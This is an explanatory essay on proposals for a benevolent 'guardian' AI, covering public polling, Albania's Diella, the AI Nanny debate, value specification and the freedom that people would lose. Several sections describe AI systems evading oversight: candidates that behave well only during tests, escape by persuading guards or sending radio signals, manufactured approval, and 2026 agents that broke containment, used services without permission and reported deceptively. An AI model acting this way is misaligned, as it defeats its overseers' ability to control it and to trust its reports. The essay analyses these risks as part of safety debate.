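People may not always welcome AI, even as a helper. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found an "AI penalty", where people viewed political discussions less favourably when AI helped to run them. Global Dialogues participants were more welcoming. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from an AI and 28.0% from a human. The Global Dialogues' younger, more digital sample could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

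### Are young people more willing?

Age predicts support for AI in government better than distrust does, at least in Europe. In the 2021 poll, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving parliamentary seats to an AI, while most people over 55 did not think it was a good idea. The Rasmussen poll left out everyone aged 40 or over, so it can't be used to check whether the same is true in the United States. Among the people it did survey, 40% of those aged 18 to 24 would let an AI control the largest militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39.

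Yet young Americans are also more likely than older ones to fear that AI will end humanity. Some of the supporters and some of the fearful may be different people. Others may expect AI to become very powerful whatever happens, and so both fear it and hope that it governs well. The polls cannot show whether today's young people will change their minds as they get older, because nobody has asked the same people again twenty years later.

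### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had begun in January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama wanted it to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from companies. According to Tirana Times, he said it would be immune to bribes, threats and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". He later explained, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, that technology has no friends and does not accept coffee, which is useful in what he called a country of cousins.

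Diella addressed parliament that month as an animated woman in traditional dress. The speech included the argument that the constitution does not mention "flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister must be a person who is accountable to citizens, which no algorithm can be.

Rama remained responsible throughout, because the president's decrees put him in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike those provisions down, but it rejected their request on 8 October 2026. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports the court's reasons, which were published a month later. The court found that Diella is a tool and not a minister, because it is a platform that has no legal personality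 and cannot act independently. It also held that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and that the official who holds a power must answer for any action taken through an AI. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have considered the substance of the complaint because a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility.

The court also said public institutions must supervise such systems and be able to suspend them if someone may have tampered with the data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). A guardian AI could not meet that requirement, because nobody could suspend it.

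In practice, Diella has had little to do with procurement. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that after a year it had no ministry, staff or budget, and that its procurement role was still in development. On 7 October, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (Abc News, 2026) reported that the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn. Most of Diella's work has been on e-Albania. In a video message quoted by 24 Orë, the government's avatar claimed to have handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 documents since January 2025.

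The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, is also suing for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as the e-Albania assistant but not as a minister. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed her case to continue. Prosecutors are also investigating the government agency that developed Diella, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports. According to 24 Orë, the investigation concerns suspected rigging of tenders but does not involve Diella's development.

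Nobody has shown that Diella favoured a company or made a wrong decision. But the investigation exposes a gap in Rama's argument, because even if an AI has no relatives to favour, the people who write its instructions and choose its data do, and they could use it to make a corrupt decision look neutral. Rama has since moved away from asking people to trust the machine. When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (quoted in Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*).

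### Would the same people accept a guardian?

Support for AI in today's politics is weak evidence of support for a permanent guardian. None of the pollsters told respondents that the AI would keep its power forever. A young American who would let an AI control public policy may assume that voters could remove it, as they can a governing party. Respondents may also have imagined a smarter version of the chatbot on their phone rather than a system that could defeat any army.

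The question about the militaries comes closest to giving an AI as much power as a guardian would have, because an AI that controlled all the largest armed forces would be very hard to remove. The Global Dialogues question about overriding authorities is the closest match for a guardian's power to overrule people, but the 28% who agreed may have been thinking of smaller cases, such as an AI that sends an ambulance through a red light.

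Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked people more directly who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. He also asked which of the 12 scenarios in his book they preferred, including the benevolent dictator and the protector god. The page reports answers from 14,866 people, but anyone could take part and the survey accompanied a book about advanced AI, so the answers are weak evidence of the wider public's views.

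People who would refuse an AI they could vote out would usually also refuse one they could not. The support in these polls is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on support for an AI that can't be voted out than to an estimate of it. Some voters might be exceptions, content with human politicians but still wanting a gatekeeper that only prevented the creation of a dangerous superintelligence.

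Other polling also suggests that most people would say no. In a Bryson Gillette survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either banned or first shown to be safe and controllable. A guardian that nobody could switch off would not satisfy them, however kind it was. The respondents were probably thinking of companies' products rather than guardians, so some might make an exception.

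A pollster could get a better answer by describing the same AI to two random halves of a representative sample. One half would hear that voters could remove it every four years, and the other half would hear that nobody could ever remove it. The difference in support would show how much people value being able to change their minds.

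## Could anyone know that a guardian AI was benevolent before giving it power?

Nobody has a method for knowing in advance whether a guardian AI would be benevolent. Developers can write down the goals they want it to have and watch how it behaves in trials, but neither shows what it would do once people could no longer stop it. If people misjudged a guardian, they could not remove it the way voters can remove a government at the next election. Building one could still be a reasonable gamble if the world were dangerous enough without it, and a simple calculation shows how safe the guardian would have to be.

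### Is a limited guardian easier to make safe?

Goertzel's case for the AI Nanny depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence. LessWrong reports that Muehlhauser and Salamon expected a safe Nanny to raise most of the same problems. Their view is plausible, because even a less intelligent system would have to know what counts as harm in order to prevent it, keep the right goals for up to two centuries as the world changes, and accept correction from thoughtful people without letting a clever speaker talk it out of its duties.

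Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a post by Althaus (2011), *LINK*, thought a Nanny might be even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply about as strongly and its makers also want it to do specific things. A Friendly AI could find its own way of doing good, whereas the Nanny must hold back technology, limit its own intelligence and step down on time.

Goertzel finds this "wholly implausible", because nobody knows whether a Friendly superintelligence could keep its goals while it repeatedly rewrote its own program. The Nanny's makers would forbid it to change itself in this way, so he considers building it "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* criticised Goertzel's confidence that he could design a working Nanny, but agreed that it would probably take less understanding than a Friendly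 AI whose goals stay stable as it modifies itself.

Goertzel is probably right about that one problem, though stable goals are an advantage only if they are the right ones. The other problems remain, because people could not follow the Nanny's reasoning or overpower it. *First human upload as AI Nanny* argues that the Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control.

Goertzel answers the fear that the Nanny would become a selfish dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for others. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on competitors, since power helps with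 almost any goal. The Nanny would also have power from the first day, so the main danger is that it would keep pursuing a goal its makers had written badly.

He admits that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution. As a safeguard, he would require the Nanny to consider that it may be misinterpreting its goals, but he concedes that it could misinterpret this requirement too. He would want people to see how the Nanny worked in practice before they gave it too much power.

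### Would a superintelligence misunderstand its orders?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives a well-known example of a badly written goal. Suppose programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness. They expect it to build a utopia, but it might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) discusses a similar example from Bostrom, in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom calls such outcomes perverse instantiations because they satisfy the wording of the goal in a way that is bad for people.

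The programmers could add a rule against jars, but they would also need one against drugs in the water supply, and so on. People want happiness to come from things like real friendships and achievements, and they disagree about which things count. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use evidence from psychology and moral philosophy to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore argues that the jar story is absurd because it requires an AI too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet foolish enough to think benevolence could mean forcing people into jars. He points out that most people would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. Bill Hibbard had made the same objection to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with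 tiny smiley faces.

Loosemore traces these stories to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which is that once the AI has reached a conclusion, nothing can make it doubt its reasoning. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities contained errors and that it sometimes had to cut a calculation short. If its programmers told it that the jar plan looked like the result of a design error, it ought to take them seriously. An AI that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contain a contradiction. Loosemore expects that even a badly designed AI would notice this and make itself safe by redesigning itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human brains do.

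The usual answer to Loosemore is that there is no contradiction, because a system can understand what people meant without having that as its goal. The AI in the story knows that its programmers did not want people put in jars. But its goal is to maximise happiness as its program defines it, and their protest shows only that they dislike the plan, not that people in jars would be less happy. An AI that doubts its own reasoning has a good reason to check that the jars would work, but no reason to change its goal.

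Natural selection, for example, made sex pleasurable because it led to children. People know this and use contraception anyway, even biologists, who understand it best. Agar mentions the same example when he sets out the case for worrying about superintelligence.

### Could intelligence correct a bad goal?

Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a system can search intelligently for ways to reach any goal, so intelligence and motivation can vary independently. They add that some very intelligent people are immoral. Goertzel accepts this in principle but doubts it in practice. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he predicts that a superintelligence built only to calculate the decimals of pi would probably end up with a "less idiotic goal" once it was connected to the real world. Muehlhauser asks why it would ever judge its own goal stupid. Giving up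 the goal would mean calculating fewer decimals, so the system would have a reason to keep it.

Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether reason can judge goals as well as beliefs, according to an article from Oxford University Press (2015). Followers of David Hume think that beliefs can be irrational but desires cannot. Immanuel Kant thought that reason could also tell people what they ought to do. If Kant was right, a sufficiently rational machine might see that its goal was wrong. But it might not act on that insight, just as people often don't do what they know they ought to do.

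Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, a separate part of the program that compares each plan with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good idea but not enough, because an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it would do that before consulting them. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. An AI told to obtain their approval could manufacture it, while one told to ask first and treat a refusal as final would have to drop the jar plan if they refused. Loosemore is right that good design could prevent the familiar scenarios, but the designers would still have to write the check correctly.

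Modern AI has weakened the stories in another way. Today's neural networks are closer to the brain-like systems Loosemore prefers than to the literal-minded machines he criticises. They usually grasp what a user means, but they do not reliably act on what they appear to understand. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. Yudkowsky and Soares were already convinced that superintelligence would be fatal, and one kind of lapse by a chatbot proves little about future systems, but it does show that an AI can state a rule without following it.

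### Whose values would it serve?

A guardian that did exactly what its makers meant could still be terrible if its makers had bad intentions. Someone asked Goertzel how people could trust the developers not to add a secret command that made the Nanny obey only them. He answered that they would have good reason not to, since others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is not very reassuring, because the developers might think control of the whole world was worth that risk. His other suggestion, to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, is better because it would make a secret command harder to hide, though the participants would still have to agree on what goals the Nanny should have.

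Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an attempt to avoid having anyone choose. He proposed it in 2004, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The AI studies what people now want and believe.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It compares these predictions across humanity.
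4. It acts where the predicted wishes agree, and holds back where they conflict.

A father might want to ban a vaccine because he believes it causes autism. The AI would predict that he would drop his objection if he knew the evidence, because he ultimately wants a healthy child, and so it would count him as a supporter of the vaccine. The Nanny's rule about majorities is a much simpler version of the same idea. It depends on what people would oppose if they knew about a plan in advance, so the only thing it changes about them is their knowledge of the plan.

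Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a good reason for looking beyond people's present wishes. If the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines and given them Greek values as a permanent goal, the machines would still be enforcing slavery. People today are probably wrong about some moral questions too, even if they can't tell which, so a guardian that enforced today's values for ever would prevent moral progress. Giving the guardian a procedure for working out what people would value if they were wiser would allow that progress.

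This danger is smaller for the AI Nanny than for a guardian with a fixed moral code. If someone had launched one in 1826, its rule about majorities would have made it follow public opinion as people turned against slavery. But its other goals would not have changed, and a guardian that controls what people may invent could also influence what they believe.

### Would people's wishes converge, and could anyone check?

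More knowledge might not lead people to the same values. Two people could agree on every fact, yet one could value individual freedom above all while the other valued obedience and tradition. Some people think it is wiser to accept who they are than to long to be someone better, and the second step of the procedure overrules them from the start. The answer could also depend on the order in which the AI imagines people learning things. Someone who reads Marx before Hayek may end up with different politics from someone who reads Hayek first. Humanity's wishes might then form several clusters, and somebody would have to choose between them.

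This objection is much stronger against a guardian that runs everything than against a narrow one. Almost everyone would presumably oppose a man-made plague, however much they learned. Tegmark's gatekeeper, or a guardian with the limited powers that Bostrom defends, might be able to act only on that kind of agreement, but it would give little guidance on how to share out wealth or raise children.

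The result would also be very hard to check. If the AI announced that a wiser humanity would want to abolish private property, it might have discovered something that people are not yet wise enough to accept, or it might have made a mistake. People could not reliably tell which unless they already had the wisdom they were asking the machine to supply. A slave-owner in ancient Greece, for example, would have concluded that a machine recommending the abolition of slavery was broken.

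Partial checks are possible. Researchers could ask an AI to predict what 500 people would think about a subject after studying it for a month, then have those people study it and compare their views with the prediction. A system that failed at this small extrapolation should not be trusted with large ones, but passing would not show that it could predict humanity's views after centuries of moral progress.

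In a 2012 exchange, Muehlhauser told Goertzel that humans remain confused about what exactly they want. He and Helm nevertheless recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics. Their recommendation is reasonable as a guide to research, but it does not yet justify giving power to an AI built on such theories.

### Why is good behaviour in a test weak evidence?

Since nobody can read a guardian's goals directly, people would have to judge it by its conduct, perhaps in the sort of trial Goertzel suggests. But an AI that understood its situation would have strong reason to behave well until it had power, whether its goals were good or bad.

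The trial might provide little evidence of benevolence if candidates can recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate guardians are benevolent, the other half only pretend to be, and all the benevolent ones pass. If 10% of the pretenders also pass, a candidate that passes is about 91% likely to be benevolent. If the pretenders recognise the trial and 90% of them pass, that probability falls to about 53%, barely above the 50% before the trial.

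Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that some models write, while working on a task, that they are probably being tested. This makes a good result harder to interpret. It does not show that the models have bad goals, because a model may simply try harder when it is tested, as a student might when an inspector is in the classroom.

No trial can reproduce the conditions that matter most, because the threat of being switched off gives an AI a reason to behave well that disappears once it rules the world. Yudkowsky warns that an AI could appear to work well during development, then produce catastrophic results once it becomes smarter than its programmers. Isolating the AI during the trial might help, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom recommend it as an extra precaution, but they would not rely on human guards to outwit a superhuman AI. Agar describes two escape routes that Bostrom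 considered, in which the AI persuades a guard to release it or uses its own circuits to send radio signals.

### What did the incidents of 2026 add?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, but their test environment failed to contain them. METR, which investigated their behaviour, reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

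S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI's agents also interacted improperly with the websites of American government bodies, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said that no private data had been stolen in the cases it had examined, and that some of the agents had been looking for public information. The agents seem to have used unauthorised methods for ordinary tasks. A guardian that did this would be harder to stop than a chatbot, because it would have police powers and no superior.

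In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). S2P Mag, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests.

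The failure came partly from an intended improvement. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) explains that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle, and that in tests it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. A guardian would need this persistence, because criminals and hostile governments would try to obstruct it. It would also have to accept some obstacles as final, such as a refusal by the people it protects.

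Developers also have some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's documentation states that GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, respected more safety limits overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring a problem from one model to the next helps a company work on reducing it. But Origo also mentions simulated tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, and GPT-6.1 then got worse on some of the measures. Improvement in one version does not guarantee improvement in the next, even when the same company builds both.

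The cancelled release shows that tests can catch bad behaviour and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of the results. It is less encouraging about a guardian AI, because OpenAI's model misbehaved while it was being watched, and a model that behaves well only when watched would be harder to catch.

### Will AI progress solve the problem?

Agar accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but he expects people to find out. He compares the problem to extending the range of electric cars. In 2016 nobody could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. He contrasts this with catching a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel, where no existing technology points towards a solution.

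He expects machines to become only gradually capable of acting in the world. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. If the ability to plan and act comes in small steps, developers can correct each generation of machines before building a more capable one. He therefore sees no need to delay AI research.

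The incidents of 2026 fit part of this account, because AI agents caused limited harm before any of them could cause a global disaster, and their developers responded. But the comparison with batteries is weak for a guardian. An engineer can measure a battery's range by driving the car until it stops, but nobody has an instrument that measures benevolence. Gradual correction would also end once people handed over power they could not take back. Agar's argument therefore supports improving AI under human control more than it supports installing a guardian.

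### How safe would a guardian have to be?

If certainty is impossible, the question becomes how much doubt is acceptable. Let *h* be the risk of an existential catastrophe without a guardian, *s* the share of that risk that a working guardian would remove, and *q* the chance that the guardian itself causes a catastrophe. With a guardian, there are two ways for things to go wrong. The guardian may fail disastrously, with probability *q*. If it does not, some of the original risk remains, because even a working guardian misses some dangers. The total risk is therefore:

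q + (1 − q)(1 − s)h

The guardian lowers the total risk only if this is less than *h*, which means that *q* must be below:

sh / (1 − (1 − s)h)

The table illustrates a case in which a working guardian removes 80% of the risk. The values of *h* come from three survey medians: sceptics in 2023 (0.12%), AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey (10%) and AI safety leaders in 2026 (25%). Those surveys defined the catastrophe differently, so the rows show how *h* affects the result, not what each group should conclude.

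| Risk without a guardian (*h*) | Highest acceptable *q* | Total risk if *q* is 5% | Total risk if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | about 0.1% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% | about 8% | 6.9% | 21.6% |
| 25% | about 21% | 9.8% | 24.0% |

Someone who agrees with the sceptics should want a guardian only if its chance of disaster, *q*, is below about 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could accept a guardian with a 20% chance of disaster and still be slightly better off. The calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad and assumes that life under a working guardian is not a catastrophe. For a permanent guardian, *q* must include everything that could go wrong for as long as it rules.

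The last row makes a guardian look attractive to the people most worried about AI, but many of them have reason to doubt the guardian too. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk at 25%. Anna attributes 20 of those points to AI systems whose makers fail to give them the right goals. A guardian is also an AI system, so if she expects developers to fail with the others, she should expect them to fail with this one. If she sets *q* at 20%, the guardian reduces her total risk by only one point. Ben mainly fears people who use AI to start wars and plagues, and he thinks alignment is fairly easy. He can consistently set *q* at 5%, which lowers his total risk from 25% to about 10%.

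When misalignment is the main source of danger, *h* and *q* therefore rise together, though they need not be equal. The guardian's makers might take more care than a company racing to release a product, which would lower *q*. But an ordinary misaligned AI has to seize power before it can do the most harm, and a guardian would start with that power, which would raise *q*. Nobody can measure either effect, but people who support a guardian because they expect alignment to fail need to explain why it would succeed for the guardian.

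### Is it better to wait?

People could also postpone the decision while researchers work on alignment. Waiting leaves humanity exposed for longer, but researchers might develop a safer guardian or find that nobody needs one. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on when the danger comes.

Suppose again that *h* is 25% over a century, and that ten years of research would cut *q* from 20% to 5%. Building the guardian now gives a total risk of 24%. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years to build it gives about 12%. But if 20 of the 25 percentage points fall within those first ten years, waiting gives about 25%, because the safer guardian arrives too late to make much difference. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone could agree with Goertzel about everything else and still reject his plan for now because they expect the danger to come later.

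Bess argues that people should postpone such machines for as long as it takes their makers to show that the machines are reliably stable and obedient. He doubts that people will wait, because the machines would give their creators immense power and the pressure of an arms race is hard to resist. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 shows that one company can hold back one model, but not that its competitors would do the same.

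A pause in calendar years might also provide less time than it seems to. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Some of those decisions could not wait for better AI systems. That is a reason to slow AI research during the wait, not just to delay the guardian. Agar would object that slower progress also delays the solution to the control problem. He may be right about research on making AI controllable, but research that makes AI more powerful does not necessarily help with that.

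### Could a different design be safer?

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin proposes using an upload, a human mind copied onto a computer, as the guardian. It would run on most computers and serve as a worldwide police force, stopping terrorists before they could act. Because uploading technology is lagging behind, Turchin thinks it more realistic to use a working model of a human mind, or a group of people equipped with narrow AI (systems that each do one kind of task).

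An upload's main advantage is that its designers would not have to write human values from scratch. People could also choose someone whose conduct they had observed for decades, which is better evidence than a short trial of an unfamiliar machine. But Goertzel's remark about power counts against this design, because if power corrupts humans, it would presumably corrupt a copy of one, and no candidate has ever held absolute power over the world. The copy might also change unpredictably if it ran a thousand times faster than a brain or if someone edited it. A group of people with narrow AI would avoid these technical problems, but they would be a human government with extraordinary powers of surveillance, and everyone else would have the usual reasons to fear such a government.

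Several narrow protective systems could be an alternative to a single guardian. In a 2007 talk published by IEET, a technology think tank, James Hughes suggested building on the international networks that detect and respond to computer viruses. Governments and security firms would develop ways to detect and counter dangerous machine minds. Other systems could look for new diseases or check orders for synthetic DNA. People could switch off any of these systems, and a fault in a DNA scanner would not give it military power.

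Modest systems that people can correct would prevent fewer disasters than a guardian, since they could not force governments to cooperate. They could still be the better choice if they were much less likely to cause a catastrophe themselves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they removed 30% of a 10% risk of catastrophe and had a 1% chance of causing one. The total risk would fall to about 8%. A guardian that removed 80% of the original risk but had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would raise the total to about 12%.

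The remaining safeguard is a date on which the guardian must hand back power. This would work well if the guardian did its job but people would be unwise to let it rule for ever. It would do little against a guardian with the wrong goals. Muehlhauser argued in his exchange with Goertzel that a superhuman AI would look for a way round any hard-wired rule that got in the way of its goals. Goertzel improves on this by making the handover one of the guardian's goals, but the guardian would still decide what counted as handing over. His version also transfers power to an even more intelligent AI, so people would have to solve the same problem again.

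A deadline is more reliable if someone other than the guardian can enforce it. For example, the guardian's hardware might stop working unless several governments renewed its permission every five years. The guardian would have a reason to keep those governments satisfied, or to deceive them, and a superintelligence might find a way to renew the permission itself. If the deadline held, people could still dismiss the guardian, and a mistake about its goals might harm them for five years rather than permanently.

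## Would people be free under a benevolent guardian?

A benevolent guardian AI that worked as intended would make people safer, but they could live as they liked only as long as it allowed. Philosophers who favor such a guardian and those who oppose it mostly agree that people would lose some freedom, but they disagree about how much the loss matters. People might lose less freedom if there were several guardians instead of one, or if people had a right to revoke a guardian's power. But nobody knows how people could reliably overrule a system far more capable than they are.

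### A kind owner's pets

In 1970, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that people want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being a pet would be terrible however kind the owner was. A much-loved dog may be free to roam the house, but its owner can shut the door at any time and the dog can't stop them.

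Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary, even if kindly meant, when the person affected has no control over it. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases is not free, because the rider could turn it round at any moment.

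On the more common view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that republicans think this view overlooks people who are unfree even though nobody is interfering with them. A slave with an easy-going master is an example. But republican freedom is less demanding in one respect. A law against dumping waste in a river interferes with a factory owner, but it need not dominate her if she and her fellow citizens control the people who make the laws.

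The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. Therefore, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

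The claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people needs the most support, and Sparrow defends it against several objections. One is that the AI would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another is that the AI could ask people what they want and do as they say. Sparrow replies that citizens control a government because they could ultimately overthrow it, but a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.

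Sparrow argues that even if engineers could make an AI that would never want to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy if it had the power to harm them. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that a machine with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its desires would also make any mistake in them permanent.

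Sparrow concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He accepts that people might sometimes have to agree to become an AI's pets, but he would call that prospect a threat rather than a promise.

His conclusion depends heavily on Pettit's definition of freedom. On the negative view, a guardian that rarely interfered and stopped warlords, kidnappers and secret police could make most people freer than they are now. Even a republican should take into account the domination that a guardian would end. A woman whose violent husband can no longer touch her is free of his domination, although she is now subject to the guardian's, like everyone else. Luck points out that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he described.

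### Would it be better if God did not exist?

Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God, whom he takes to have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's choices, and people could neither control this interference nor overthrow God. They would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look one another in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Many people, including some who do not believe in God, hope that God does exist, and Luck argues that they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

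Luck chooses the premise that people should want to be free. He thinks they should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as possible while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. If the friendly AI can never act against human interests, the attack goes ahead. If it can do so when that is right, it prevents the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is clearly the better one to have.

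Luck concedes that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it were friendly, and that they would be less free. But he denies that this settles whether they should want one, because freedom is one good among several and most people would give up some of it to prevent an atrocity.

Luck's examples do not quite justify a guardian, though. The AI in his story stops people from killing others, while a guardian may also overrule people for their own good. His example of that is parents, who dominate their children and arguably should, because children could not otherwise get adequate care and intimacy. But he admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not. Parents also usually lose their power when the child grows up, while Hinton's AI mothers would keep theirs.

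The comparison with God is also imperfect, because nobody would be responsible for creating God, whereas some people would have to build the guardian and impose it on everyone else. A person could hope that a good God exists and still object to a company or a government trying to make one. Some atheists also hope there is no God, for much the same reason that Sparrow does not want a superintelligence, so the comparison will not persuade them.

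Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. Even so, he has shown that Sparrow's argument needs the further premise that the freedom people would lose is worth more than what they would gain.

Rost (2026) supports Sparrow's diagnosis in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The paper considers a superintelligence with power over a limited area, such as monitoring existential risks. Under a constitution, humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must regularly renew its mandate, and the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. Rost argues that it would still dominate people. When a human institution has too much power, reformers can narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but no reform would remove the difference in intelligence between humans and a superintelligence.

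Rost discusses the objection that his criteria come from democratic theory and so were bound to count against an AI ruler. He answers that the same criteria give mixed results for existing bodies, such as central banks and the European Commission, so not every unelected institution fails his test. Someone who judges governments only by their results could still reject the test itself, and Rost accepts that a theory based on results might lead to a more permissive conclusion.

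### Should the wise rule?

The idea of a guardian AI resembles one in Plato's *Republic*, where philosophers rule after decades of training. The guardians may not own property, so that they have no private fortune to pursue. Plato compares the state to a ship, which should be steered by someone who understands navigation.

The political scientist Robert Dahl answered Plato's case for guardianship in two chapters of *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) and more briefly in *On Democracy* (1998). He agrees that most people are right to trust a doctor or a pilot. But a patient who follows her doctor's advice still decides for herself whether to have an operation. A government can also enforce its decisions with prison or even death, so people have more reason to keep control of it.

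Many of Dahl's other objections concern the weaknesses of human rulers. The table sorts them by whether they would still apply to a superintelligence that was benevolent and worked properly.

| Dahl's objection to guardians | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has expert knowledge of how best to achieve aims such as helping the poor | Much less, though some things might be unpredictable even for a superintelligence |
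| Power corrupts rulers, who come to favour themselves and their families | No, if it keeps meaning well |
| Guardians who choose their own successors may create an oligarchy of birth | No, if it needs no successor |
| Someone must choose the first guardians and obtain people's consent | Yes |
| People need a way to remove guardians who abuse their power | Yes, unless they can be certain that it will never change |
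| Policies require moral choices between good ends | Partly |
| Taking expert advice is different from giving up the final say | Yes |

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) applies the objection about moral choices to nuclear weapons. He says that probably no policies support the idea of guardians better than those on nuclear weapons, because they are so complex and so much depends on them. But he argues that technical knowledge cannot answer whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, whether it should destroy an enemy's cities after enemy missiles have destroyed its own, or when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl sees no reason to think that weapons experts are especially good at answering these questions, and suspects their training may even dull their moral sense.

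If moral questions have correct answers, a superintelligence might find more of them than people do, because it would reason much better. But some choices may have no single right answer. A town might have to choose between a forest and the jobs a mine would bring. A guardian could predict exactly how each option would affect every resident without discovering which one the town *ought* to prefer. It could find out what most residents want, but then it would be carrying out their decision rather than making it for them.

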